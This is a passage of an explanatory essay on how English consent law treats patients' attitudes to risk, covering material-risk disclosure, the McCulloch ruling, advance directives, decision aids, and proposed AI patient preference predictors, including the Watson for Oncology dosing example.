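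Under the older *Bolam* test, a doctor who didn't mention a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing. The court replaced this with a duty to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Mulheron (2026), in *Ten years on*, explains that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position might consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would.

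A patient's attitude to risk can therefore affect what a doctor has to tell them. In one of about 100 cases that Mulheron reviewed, a man had a severe stroke after a novel keyhole operation on a brain tumour. His wife told the court that he avoided unnecessary risks, even distrusting blood donation, and would not have agreed to be a "guinea pig". Her evidence helped to show that the risk was material to him. Courts can also consider that a patient was unusually willing to take a risk, as with a mother who placed great value on a natural birth.

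Patients have less legal control over which treatments they hear about. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors need only discuss treatments that are reasonable under the *Bolam* test. Critics said this brought paternalism back. Mulheron defends the ruling, arguing that judging whether a treatment is suitable takes clinical expertise and that courts can still reject illogical medical opinion.

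In *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms*, Sarela (2023) notes that British doctors must already make decisions jointly with patients. Sarela interprets Makins as asking doctors to consider a patient's risk attitude when they draw up the list of options. Under *McCulloch*, doctors may leave out a risky treatment that they and responsible colleagues would consider unsuitable. A bold patient who wants that treatment can't insist on it, although a cautious patient can refuse everything on the list.

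Makins points out that advance directives, which apply when patients lose the ability to decide, carry considerable legal weight even when they seem unwise. Someone could use one to record their attitude to risk as well as their values, for example by stating the largest risk of death they would accept from an operation that might let them walk again.

Decision aids, which are leaflets or online tools that set out the options, typically give the odds and ask patients what matters most to them. This helps patients apply their own attitude to risk, but it doesn't measure that attitude for a doctor who may later have to choose for them. Asking about it directly seems feasible. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* found that patients, carers and staff could discuss risk in a structured way, and that they were generally less willing to take risks with health than with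 money.

Involving patients more in a decision doesn't guarantee a better choice. *Shared Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality* mathematically models when tailoring care to a patient's stated preferences helps, given that doctors' predictions are uncertain and patients often misunderstand the trade-offs.

### When an AI predicts what a patient would want

A patient preference predictor is a proposed system that would estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would choose, based mainly on what similar people want. Mainz (2023) raises an objection based on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Mainz considers it a reason against such a system, though perhaps not a decisive one.

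The objection is especially relevant to risk because a system that learns from patients' choices will learn how cautious they are, even if they wish they were bolder. Even a perfect prediction of what Makins's regretful patient would choose would give the doctor the wrong answer. The system would also combine the patient's values, caution and misunderstandings in a single recommendation, so nobody could correct one without the others. A better system would estimate each separately and show the doctor which of the patient's statements supported each estimate.

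Medical AI can also apply one place's attitudes to risk to patients elsewhere. Mulheron describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained on data from a single New York cancer hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its advice reflected American prescribing habits, whereas they regularly gave patients lower doses to limit side effects. Some scholars think doctors should tell patients about the data behind such advice, but English courts have not yet decided whether the law requires it.

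If nobody knows a patient's attitude to risk, Zhou would let the answer depend on how often a decision comes up and how many people it affects. For rare decisions, the person choosing may use any reasonable attitude to risk if few people are affected, but must avoid risk if many are. For frequent decisions, which would usually include those of an AI system used by thousands of hospitals, they must maximise expected utility. But good results for other patients don't compensate one who dies in surgery, any more than other users' gains compensate one who loses their savings, so frequency alone is a weak reason to disregard a patient's probable caution. Hospitals could avoid much of this problem by asking patients about their attitude to risk on admission, while most can still answer.
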